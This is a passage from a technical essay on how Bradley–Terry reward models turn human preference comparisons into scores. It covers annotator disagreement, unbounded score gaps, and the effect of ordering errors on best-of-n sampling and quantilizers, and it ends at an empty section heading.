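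Separating 90% from 91.1% takes a lot of data. Suppose we know the two 75% frequencies exactly and only have to measure how often A beats C. After n judgements, the standard error of that frequency is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), or 0.3/√n. The predictions differ by 0.0113, which equals two standard errors when n is about 2,800. Even with that many judgements, if Thurstone's model were true, a test would reject Bradley–Terry only about half the time, because chance error is as likely to reduce the observed difference as to increase it. If we also have to estimate the other two frequencies, we need about 5,500 judgements of each pair for the difference to equal two standard errors. Stronger preferences make the test easier. When A beats B and B beats C in 90% of judgements, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, and if we again know those two frequencies exactly, just under 1,000 judgements of A against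 C are enough.

Testing many overlapping pairs at once is more efficient. Makur and Singh measure misfit by, roughly, the root-mean-square difference between the true frequencies and those of the closest model with a given link. They count a misfit as detectable if some test has worst-case false-alarm and miss rates that add up to at most 1/2. When annotators compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest detectable misfit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the number of judgements per pair halves it. For sparser designs, such as a single cycle of comparisons, their upper and lower bounds do not match. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves matching bounds for Bradley–Terry itself under its own conditions on the comparison graph.

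The chatbot arena comes close to this design. With about 200 votes per pair, no single set of three models could distinguish the two links, but 130 models form more than 350,000 such sets. Reward-modelling data usually have no sets of three, because each response appears in only one comparison. If every response can have its own score, any of these links can exactly fit any frequency other than 0% or 100% on an isolated pair. A logistic gap of 1.10 and a normal gap of 0.67 both reproduce 75%, and there is no other pair to test them against.

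Pooling similar pairs makes some testing possible again, but it also introduces a larger source of misfit. Suppose half of a data set's questions are medical and half are casual, and each has a direct, a middling and a rambling answer. On medical questions, annotators choose the direct answer over the middling one in 90% of judgements, and the middling over the rambling one equally often. On casual questions, both frequencies are 56.2%. If Bradley–Terry holds exactly within each kind, annotators choose the direct answer over the rambling one in 98.8% of medical judgements and 62.2% of casual ones. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds is fitted to the averages, which are 73.1%, 73.1% and 80.5%. The product rule applied to the first two predicts 88.1% for the third, so Bradley–Terry appears to fail by 7.6 percentage points, several times the difference between the logistic and normal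 links in the example above. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models for such populations, which average several Bradley–Terry models, but call them notoriously difficult to analyse.

### When the labels never conflict

The formula infers the gap between two responses' scores from how often their labels disagree, so if the labels on a pair are unanimous, fitting widens the gap without limit. The same happens with many responses if some set of scores puts every labelled pair in the order the labels give. Doubling those scores doubles every gap and reduces the loss on every pair, so no finite scores fit best. This also applies to a reward model that takes a weighted sum of features, because doubling the weights doubles the scores.

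Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. When each item has its own score, a finite best fit exists and is unique, up to an added constant, if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 judgements and both always beat C. The gap between A and B settles at about 1, but C's score falls without limit.

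The gap can depend heavily on when training stops. The slope of the loss at gap d has size 1/(1 + e^d). If training follows that slope in small steps from a gap of zero, the gap satisfies d + e^d = 1 + T, where T is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The gap is 2.2 at T = 10, 4.6 at T = 100 and 6.9 at T = 1,000. The model then predicts that A wins 90%, 99% or 99.9% of the time, although the labels are the same.

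Developers can instead penalise large gaps. Adding (λ/2)d² to the loss stops the gap d from growing past the point where 1/(1 + e^d) = λd. For a pair with unanimous labels, the gap is 1.6 with λ = 0.1, 3.4 with λ = 0.01, and 5.2 with λ = 0.001. Fang and colleagues explain that such a penalty amounts to a prior belief that scores follow a normal distribution. They also describe a prior that is equivalent to adding fictitious comparisons. If ten annotators all choose A, adding one imaginary win for each response makes the odds 11 to 1 and the gap 2.4. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, uses the same loss without the penalty, so its gaps are also unbounded.

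Pukdee and colleagues found an average reward gap of 10.8 after training on HH-RLHF. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means odds of about 49,000 to 1 that the higher-scored response is preferred. Such odds are hard to believe when the reward model ordered only 74% of test pairs correctly, even allowing for the mismatch between the training and test sets. The cause may be that a linear layer with thousands of weights can rank most of 10,000 training pairs correctly, so little conflict remains to limit the gaps.

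### When Bradley–Terry holds exactly

Pukdee and colleagues work out which conditional preference distributions the Bradley–Terry model can represent without error. With P(x, y, y′) again standing for the probability of prompt x, winner y and loser y′, the model can do so if and only if some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every compared pair. The left side is the odds that y beats y′. Under Bradley–Terry those odds are the exponential of the score gap, so h(x, y) is exp(r(x, y)). In the other direction, taking the logarithm of any suitable h gives the scores. This is the product rule in a general form, because multiplying such ratios from A to B and from B to C cancels h(x, B).

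They then describe a way of collecting data that always meets the condition. For each prompt, draw a winner from a distribution p⁺ and, independently, a loser from a distribution p⁻. The odds that y beats y′ are then p⁺(y) p⁻(y′) / (p⁺(y′) p⁻(y)), which has the required form, and the score is

r(x, y) = log( p⁺(y given x) / p⁻(y given x) ).

The score is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's share of winners to its share of losers. Suppose A, B and C each make up a third of losers, but 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of winners. Their scores are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Adding 1.31 to each gives our original scores of 2, 1 and 0.

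The converse of the theorem also holds. If Bradley–Terry can represent a set of choice frequencies, some pair of independent distributions for winners and losers would produce the same frequencies, even if the data actually arose another way.

A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the scores measure how good the responses are. A developer might take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, without asking anyone to compare them. A response 20 times as likely to come from the strong model as from the weak one would score log 20, or 3.0. If the strong model opened with a certain phrase more often than the weak one did, that phrase would raise the score, whether or not readers liked it.

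Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model when winners and losers are strongly dependent, for example when someone writes each winner by editing the loser. They add that independence may be difficult to test in data as complex as text. Dependence alone doesn't prove that the model fails, since isolated pairs with frequencies between 0 and 1 always satisfy the ratio condition. But if the edited version wins every time, the odds are infinite and no finite scores can represent them.

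### When it does not hold

Training still returns scores when no scores can reproduce the frequencies. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, the Bradley–Terry loss equals

E[ KL( observed choice frequency ‖ σ(score gap) ) ],

where the average runs over compared pairs, weighted by how often each appears in the data. The KL divergence here compares the observed and predicted chances of a win. With unlimited data, training finds the closest set of frequencies that Bradley–Terry allows, which they call a projection.

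They checked this in a simulation by constructing two sets of choice frequencies with the same best-fitting scores, one that Bradley–Terry could represent and one that it couldn't. For the set it couldn't represent, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the root-mean-square error in those scores from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice frequencies fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because the scores were converging on values that still predicted many choices badly. For the set it could represent, that error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

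Because the average is weighted, the fitted scale also depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose A beats B and B beats C in 75% of judgements, but A beats C in 60%. No Bradley–Terry scores give these frequencies. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit puts A 0.49 above B and B 0.49 above C. If A–C comparisons are a tenth as common as each of the other two, both gaps are 0.96. If they are ten times as common, both gaps are 0.24. The annotators' choice frequencies and the order of the responses are the same in all three cases, but the largest gap is four times the smallest.

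With cyclic preferences, the weights can change the order as well. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of judgements. If every pair is compared equally often, all three get the same score. If A and B are compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted order is A, C, B. If B and C are compared ten times as often instead, the order is B, A, C.

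## Do choice frequencies measure how strongly people prefer something?

Even when a Bradley–Terry model fits every choice frequency perfectly, its score gaps describe only how reliably people choose one response over another. It takes a further argument to conclude that they also show how much better people think the response is. That argument has three premises:

- People's judgements of the same pair vary.
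- The judgements vary less when the difference in value is larger.
- This relation between value and variation is the same for every pair.

If all three premises are true, a more lopsided vote always means a larger difference in value, so choice frequencies rank preferences by strength, and a link function converts those frequencies into numerical strengths. There is good evidence for the first two premises, but the third, that every pair behaves alike, often fails.

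### Why judgements vary

Many experiments have found that people who face the same choice repeatedly often choose differently, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) note in *Time Will Tell*. In data pooled from many annotators, however, much of the variation is disagreement between people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They read samples of the disputed pairs and traced most disagreements to matters such as length, format or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disputed pairs from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

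In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. If they split evenly, Bradley–Terry gives the two responses equal scores, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

### Larger differences are easier to judge

In experiments on perception, people pick the brighter light or the louder sound more often when the difference is larger. Psychologists call this relation the psychometric function, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count it among the most robust findings in their field. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, judging each time which was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in every trial. When the choices of all participants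 were pooled, how often they picked a bar followed a logistic curve in that difference.

Experimenters can't set the true difference between two preferences as they can set a difference in brightness, but an experiment that Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951 came close. They offered people bets and assumed that a bet someone accepted about half the time was worth the same to that person as declining it. They used these bets alone to estimate the utility of different sums of money. In the remaining bets, people chose the option with the higher utility more often when the utility difference was larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this is the psychometric function again, with subjective value in place of brightness.

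### Is the relation the same for every pair?

Whitfill and Slocum describe two comparisons. In the first, the responses differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements the same gap in reward, although avoiding the dangerous advice matters far more.

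When nearly all annotators agree, choice frequencies can barely show how much stronger one preference is than another. Suppose people choose the correct spelling in 99% of judgements, which gives a reward gap of 4.6 under the Bradley–Terry model. If correcting the medical advice is worth 100 times as much, its gap should be 460. The model then predicts that an annotator picks the dangerous advice about once in 10²⁰⁰ judgements, which is far less often than annotators click the wrong button.

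The spelling correction also gets a large gap because it is easy to judge. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models the ease of a comparison as depending on the difference in value between the options divided by how dissimilar they are. Comparisons are easiest when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, as with the essay and its misspelt copy. A response that is much better overall but also longer and more technical is harder to judge, because the reader must weigh these qualities against each other. In this model, the majority still chooses the more valuable response, but the size of the majority depends on the ratio of the value difference to the dissimilarity.

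Whitfill and Slocum also object that the amounts annotators say they would pay for improvements do not follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence than their example, because Bradley–Terry makes an assumption about the noise in judging any one pair but none about how the true gaps are distributed across pairs.

### What frequencies show without assumptions about noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues examine what we can infer about preferences from choices if we assume nothing about the shape of the noise. In their model, each time a person compares A with B, a utility difference is drawn at random, and the person chooses A if it is positive. The draws average to the true difference, u(A) − u(B). The frequency of choosing A is how often the draws are positive, which does not determine their average.

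Suppose, for simplicity, that the draw is +1 in 73% of judgements and −4 in the other 27%. People choose A 73% of the time, but the average draw is 0.73 − 1.08 = −0.35, so B has the higher utility. A distribution like this exists for any choice frequency strictly between 0 and 1. So without restrictions on the noise, we can't infer anything about preferences from choice frequencies, not even which option people prefer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that specialists already knew this result but rarely state it. The usual models avoid the problem by assuming that the draws are symmetric around their average, which gives the average the same sign as most of the draws.

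The assumption of symmetry can fail in ordinary cases. In one example, a person chooses between a sure $1 and a 1-in-20 chance of $20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the sure dollar 60% of the time, but the lottery has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because its advantage can reach 2.31 while the dollar's never exceeds 0.83. This result depends on the choice of unit. The example gives $1 a utility of 1 whatever the person's attitude to risk. If $20 has a fixed utility of 1 instead, the sure dollar averages 0.096 and the lottery 0.05, so the majority choice also has the higher average.

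Response times can restore the inference from frequency to order. The added assumption is that people choose faster when the utility difference they experience in that judgement is larger. Experiments support this too. In the experiment with tilted bars, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. If a few very large differences lie behind the choices of B, as in the example with +1 and −4, those choices should be quick. Slow choices of B would instead suggest that the differences behind them were small. Let p be the share of judgements that favour A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that people have made by time t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has at least as high a utility as B if

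(1 − p) · F_B(t) ≤ p · F_A(t) at every time t.

In other words, if we time every judgement from its start, the number of people who have chosen A must never fall below the number who have chosen B. Suppose 73 of 100 people eventually choose A. If A leads by 10 to 5 after five seconds and never falls behind, we can infer a preference for A. If B leads by 20 to 10 after five seconds, the test is inconclusive. Because A must also lead at the end, response times can confirm that the majority's choice has the higher utility or leave this in doubt, but they can never show that the minority's choice does.

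If the noise is symmetric, response times also help to measure the size of a gap. Let d be the average utility difference in favour of A, and p the share of judgements in favour of A. Draws above 2d are as common as draws below zero, so they make up 1 − p of all judgements. They produce the fastest choices of A and account for a fraction (1 − p)/p of all choices of A. When p is 0.73, that fraction is 37%, so the time by which people have made 37% of their choices of A is the response time for a difference of exactly 2d. A shorter time means a larger gap. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to rank two options when people have compared each with a third. The method works even if judgements of one pair are noisier than judgements of the other, but response times must depend on utility differences in the same way for both pairs. That may be hard to ensure with text, because long responses take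 longer to read whatever their quality.

### How disagreement becomes a score gap

When choices vary because people have different preferences, Bradley–Terry training combines those preferences into a ranking by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each response that can be set independently of the others.

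At the best fit, each response's predicted wins must add up to its observed wins, apart from a small correction if training penalises large scores. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so responses with more observed wins also have higher scores.

Suppose 70% of annotators value responses A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the other 30% value them at 0, 10 and 1. Each annotator always chooses the response they value more.

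| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 70% of annotators | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 30% of annotators | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Average utility | 1.4 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Borda count | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 1.82 | 1.66 | 0 |

A beats each of the others in 70% of judgements, and B always beats C. The fitted scores therefore rank A first, although B has by far the highest average utility if the two groups' utilities share a unit. If the minority valued B at 1.5 instead of 10, B's average would fall to 1.15 and A would have the highest average. The labels would be the same, so no method that uses only the labels can get the order right in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labels depend on hidden context, such as which group a judge belongs to, even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the order of average utility.

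Borda count also differs from majority rule. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of annotators, A still beats both other responses head to head, but its Borda count is 0.60 and B's is 0.70. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, which may not choose an option that beats every other head to head. In our example, B ranks above A whenever the majority is smaller than two thirds, however much anyone values the responses.

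The Borda count of a response can also be written as its average percentile across annotators, where the percentile is the share of responses that an annotator values less. B is at the top of the minority's ranking whether its value is 10 or 1.5, so the average loses that difference. This gives extreme preferences less weight than an average of utilities would, which Siththaranjan and colleagues regard as good or bad depending on the case. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

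They also tested the theorem with simulated comparisons. Each item was a number *a* between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was *a*. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was either 2*a* or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average utility was still *a*. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the average utility. An item at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.50, well below the 0.89 of an item at 0.79.

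### Limited attention

Xing studies annotators who miss differences because noticing them takes effort. A subtle mistake in medical advice may matter enormously, yet if few annotators spot it, the vote will be close to even. Xing models the log-odds that an annotator chooses one response over another as

log-odds = η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is how much of that difference gets through, and η is a default tendency, for example to pick the longer or better-formatted response. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair.

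Xing restates the Bradley–Terry product rule for odds as a cycle criterion. Under this criterion, some set of scores reproduces the frequencies exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The log-odds meet the criterion if β is the same for every pair and η is zero, and the scores are then the true values multiplied by β. If attention varies, the log-odds usually don't meet it.

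In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators pay close attention when comparing B with C and little attention to the other pairs. At one strength of signal, A beats B in 60% of judgements, A beats C in 60% and B beats C in 88%. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero, so no set of scores fits these frequencies exactly. With equal numbers of each comparison, the closest fit gives A, B and C scores of 0.98, 1.11 and 0, which puts B above A. This reversal follows from the rule about total wins, since B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%.

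Passing the cycle test would not settle the matter, because different combinations of value, attention and default can produce the same frequencies. If A beats B in 73% of judgements, the log-odds are 1, and each of these explanations fits:

| True difference, A minus B | Attention β | Default η | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, annotators favour A because of its format, although B is better. Xing proves that for any set of true values, some defaults make the model match the observed frequencies exactly. More labels cannot help, since they only measure the same log-odds more precisely. If we rule out defaults, the majority must favour the better response in every compared pair, but the differences in value can still be any size. The frequencies then determine which response in each compared pair is better, but not how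 strongly it is preferred.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a milder case, in which annotators are less consistent on some prompts than on others. For example, they might judge poems more erratically than arithmetic. Every loop of comparisons within a single prompt then passes the cycle test, but the gaps between responses to one prompt can't be compared with the gaps between responses to another.

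Xing applied the cycle test to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log-odds that no scores could represent was 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The result is only borderline significant if ties count as half a win for each side, and the misfit is tiny in practice, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. The result also doesn't show that attention is the cause, because the votes pool many people and prompts. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines a similar ambiguity in economic experiments, working out which violations of strong stochastic transitivity could come from hard comparisons alone, which from differences between people alone, and which require both.

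### Where frequency does carry magnitude

Choice frequencies indicate how strongly people prefer one response to another when the noise is perceptual and similar across pairs. Two responses of nearly equal value are then hard to tell apart, just as two nearly equal weights are, and a more lopsided vote indicates a larger difference. Xing's result for uniform attention without defaults is stronger, since the log-odds are then proportional to the true differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a weaker condition that is enough for the order alone. If the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility, even if the noise isn't the kind that Bradley–Terry assumes.

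These conditions are most plausible when one person judges many pairs that differ in the same respect, such as summaries of one article with more or fewer factual mistakes. They are less plausible when the data combine choices from different people. In the experiment with tilted bars, the slope of the logistic curve ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. With the same one-step difference, the least sensitive participant would therefore choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

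A mismatch between choices and stated values doesn't by itself refute the argument either. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) re-examined experiments in which people chose the safer of two gambles more often than their stated valuations implied. They show that stable preferences can produce such mismatches if choices and valuations are noisy in different ways. Under their strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments and 12% of 424 newer ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments when they used data linking each person's choices to their valuations and assumed normal distributions. However, the deviations had no consistent direction.

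The gaps between a reward model's scores can measure how strongly people prefer one response to another only if the model also learns how often people choose each one. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave disputed pairs gaps similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. They also tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a large Bradley–Terry reward model, on MultiPref. The model gave the response it favoured an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.76 when most annotators had called the pair a tie.

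## When is the order of responses all that an optimiser needs?

Errors in the gaps between scores don't affect an optimiser that ignores those gaps. Best-of-n sampling ignores them because it only selects the highest-scoring of n responses. Some recent training methods also replace scores with ranks before using them. In both cases, the order of the responses determines what the optimiser does. It does not always determine whether the result is good, because that can depend on how bad the worst responses are.

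### The argument from order consistency

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need not get the gaps right. Developers want it in order to find good responses, and a monotone transformation of the scores leaves the best response at the top. The learned reward r̂ therefore has to meet only one condition. For any two responses y₁ and y₂, to prompts x₁ and x₂,

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0,

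where r is the true reward. The product is positive when both rewards put the two responses in the same order. If the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, learned scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 pass the test.

The condition also applies when x₁ and x₂ are different prompts. Best-of-n doesn't require this, since it only compares responses to the same prompt.

Nobody observes the true reward, so developers can only compare the learned order with annotators' labels. Sun and colleagues define order consistency as the probability that the two agree. To relate the labels to the true order, they assume that annotators are more likely to be right when the two responses differ more in true reward, as in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. They prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels also gets the true order right for most pairs, because it can misorder a pair only if it disagrees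 with the label or the label is wrong.

The theorem requires cleaner data than developers usually have. It applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of labels and annotators are right more than 90% of the time on most pairs. If annotators were right 75% of the time, even a reward model that ordered every pair correctly would agree with only 75% of their labels.

The argument also requires an optimiser that can reach the best response to each prompt. Sun and colleagues name sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, in which a system picks one option in each situation and receives its reward. An optimiser that can pick any response will pick A under either set of scores. But if it can only choose between always answering B and tossing a coin between A and C, the better choice depends on the gaps between the scores.

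### Why best-of-n uses only ranks

Replacing every score r with m(r), where m is any strictly increasing function, doesn't change the probability that best-of-n returns a given response. For any two responses, r(y) > r(y′) if and only if m(r(y)) > m(r(y′)), and ties remain ties. The same response in any batch of n therefore has the highest score before and after the change. The batch comes from the reference policy, which doesn't depend on the scores.

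If no two responses have the same score, we can write this probability down. Let F(y) be the probability that the reference policy produces a response scoring no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it produces one scoring strictly lower. The winner of n draws is y if all the draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower:

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Best-of-2 then returns A with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, B with probability (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 3/9, and C with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. These probabilities are the same whether the scores are 2, 1 and 0 or 1.2, 1 and 0.

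Real language models have so many possible responses that each one is very unlikely. We can then describe a response by its quantile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) analyses best-of-n through such quantiles. The reference policy's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1. Two results follow by integration:

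- The average quantile is n/(n + 1), so best-of-4 beats a response from the reference policy 80% of the time, as judged by the reward model.
- The KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for best-of-4.

Neither formula contains a score, but the average value of the response that best-of-n returns depends on the gaps between the responses' values. With values of 2, 1 and 0, best-of-2 averages 1.44, compared with 1 for always answering B. With values of 1.2, 1 and 0, it averages exactly 1, so the two policies tie. The order is therefore enough to run best-of-2, but not to decide whether it is better than always answering B.

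### Training a classifier to learn the order

If only the order matters, developers need not use the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, one labelled a winner and the other a loser. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict whether each response won without seeing the other, and its predicted log-odds serve as the score. If it classifies both responses in a pair correctly, it also orders them correctly, so its rate of misordered pairs is at most the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. Because training the classifier doesn't involve score gaps, developers can use off-the-shelf methods such as decision trees.

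The classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it is compared with. If annotators compare A, B and C equally often and follow the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the responses win 81%, 50% and 19% of their comparisons. The classifier then scores them 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which is the right order. Unequal opponents can reverse the order, a bias that random pairing avoids. Suppose annotators compare A only with a response whose score is 3, and B only with C. A wins 27% of the time and B wins 73%, so a classifier that could score each response separately would put B above A.

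Sun and colleagues tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs. They used six base models (three open language models and a fine-tuned version of each) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data sets. They labelled the comparisons with an existing "golden" reward model instead of human annotators, and simulated errors in 5% to 38% of labels. To evaluate each learned reward model, they generated 500 responses per test prompt, selected the one with the highest learned score, and measured how much this raised the golden reward.

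The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. But Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

Best-of-500 uses only the ranks of the responses, so any order-preserving transformation of a reward model's scores would leave the result unchanged. The test therefore cannot detect lost information about the gaps between scores. The experiments compare how well the methods learn the order, especially near the top, but do not show whether accurate gaps would help another optimiser. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n partly because training a separate language model for each of the 12,000 settings would have been too expensive.

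They also found that annotators label the order more accurately when they compare responses to different prompts. Two random responses to one prompt are often similar in quality and hard to tell apart. If their quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, only 67.5% of labels are correct. Pairing responses across prompts widens the average gap in quality, so more labels are correct. Reward models trained on such pairs selected better responses, and the improvement was largest where responses to the same prompt were most alike.

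### What happens when the order contains mistakes

Best-of-n is rank-invariant, so errors in the spacing of scores cannot harm it, but errors in their order can. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out how much harm ordering errors do. They judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response has a higher true reward than one from the reference policy, with ties counting half.

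The reward model is judged by its pairwise error ε, which is an average over pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy. A pair counts as 1 if the learned and true rewards give different winners, 1/2 if only one of them gives a tie, and 0 otherwise. For example, if A, B and C are equally likely and their true scores are 2, 1 and 0, learned scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 have a pairwise error of zero, although their average squared error is 0.21. Learned scores that swap A and B have a pairwise error of 2/9, because two of the nine possible draws contain both A and B.

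Best-of-n also has to find good responses in the first place. Sriraman and Block compare it with an arbitrary rival policy π*, which may favour responses that the reference policy π₀ rarely produces. They measure this difficulty by E_M(π* ‖ π₀), which adds up the probability that π* gives to responses beyond M times their reference probability. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n's win rate falls short of the rival's by at most

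n · ε · log(1/ε) + E_M(π* ‖ π₀), where M = n / log(1/ε).

Drawing more responses makes it easier to find the rare ones that π* favours, so the excess E_M shrinks. It also increases the chance of drawing a response that the reward model overrates, so the error term n · ε · log(1/ε) grows. The best n balances the two. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples from the reference policy and uses the learned scores can beat this by more than a logarithmic factor.

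An earlier analysis by Audrey Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal. Their result is compatible with Sriraman and Block's, because Huang and colleagues assumed a small squared error and judged policies by expected true reward. Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the better measure, since developers typically have only comparisons and may never observe a true numerical reward.

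Best-of-n can eventually fail as n grows, even if the reward model orders nearly all pairs correctly. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses is worse than all the others, but the reward model scores these bad responses highest and orders all other pairs correctly. It misorders a pair only when exactly one response is bad, so its pairwise error is about 0.2%. But best-of-n returns a bad response whenever it draws one, which becomes more likely as n increases.

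| Number of draws n | Chance of returning a bad response | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% |
| 31 | 3% | 94% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |

No monotone transformation of the scores can fix this, because the mistake is in the order.

### Choosing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that stops getting worse as n grows. They look for the policy that maximises the average learned score minus R_max · E_M(π ‖ π₀), where R_max is the highest possible score. Raising a response's probability above M times its reference value would add a penalty at least as large as any gain in score, so a policy can reach the maximum without exceeding that cap. This policy gives the highest-scoring responses M times their reference probability until the probabilities add up to 1, so it samples from the top 1/M of the reference policy's responses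 and keeps their relative frequencies.

In practice, one can draw n responses and return one at random from the n/M with the highest scores. With M = 10 and n = 1,000, the choice is among the best 100. Although the objective averages the scores, its solution depends only on their order. A smaller penalty could make the solution more complicated.

AI safety researchers call a policy of this form a quantilizer. Its main protection is the cap on probabilities. In the example with one bad response in a thousand, M = 10 limits the chance of returning a bad one to 1%, however many responses we draw, and the win rate settles at about 94%. For any non-negative measure of harm, the cap also limits the policy's average harm to M times the reference policy's, even if the reward model ranks the most harmful responses first. This guarantee is useful only if the reference policy rarely does serious harm.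 If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million responses, a quantilizer with M = 10 could cause one once in 100,000.

Developers still have to choose M. If M is too small, the policy hardly improves on the reference policy, and if it is too large, mistakes at the top of the order matter more. Sriraman and Block therefore expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless developers need performance that doesn't decline with more draws.

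They also show that the more elaborate method of Huang and colleagues, which penalises departures from the reference policy differently, can do much worse on win rate. They extend their results to win rates against another model, such as a strong commercial one. If that model produces no response more than L times as often as the reference policy does, the bound on the loss grows by at most a factor of about L.

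### Why a small pairwise error does not protect the average reward

Pairwise error weights all mistakes equally, however much true reward they lose. In the example with one bad response in a thousand, best-of-10 returns a bad response about 1% of the time. This lowers the average true reward by about 0.01 if a bad response has a true reward of −1, and by about 100 if it has a true reward of −10,000. In both cases, the pairwise error is 0.2% and the win rate is 90%.

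Sriraman and Block prove a general version of this point. Suppose the reward model gives the same top score to a tenth of the reference policy's responses. Nearly all of these are worth some amount c, but a hidden group, one in a thousand of all responses, is worth nothing. The scores don't distinguish the hidden group from the rest, so for any selection method, some choice of hidden group makes up at least 1% of the top-scoring responses it returns. A policy that avoided the hidden group would gain at least 0.01c on average. The pairwise error is about 0.1% whatever the value of c, so increasing c can make the loss arbitrarily large.

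The loss is unbounded only because the proof puts no upper limit on the true reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guaranteed loss in this example is 0.01. An order with few mistakes can be good enough when the developer knows that no single response can be very bad. The developer has to get that information about scale from a source other than the comparisons.

### Turning scores into quantiles

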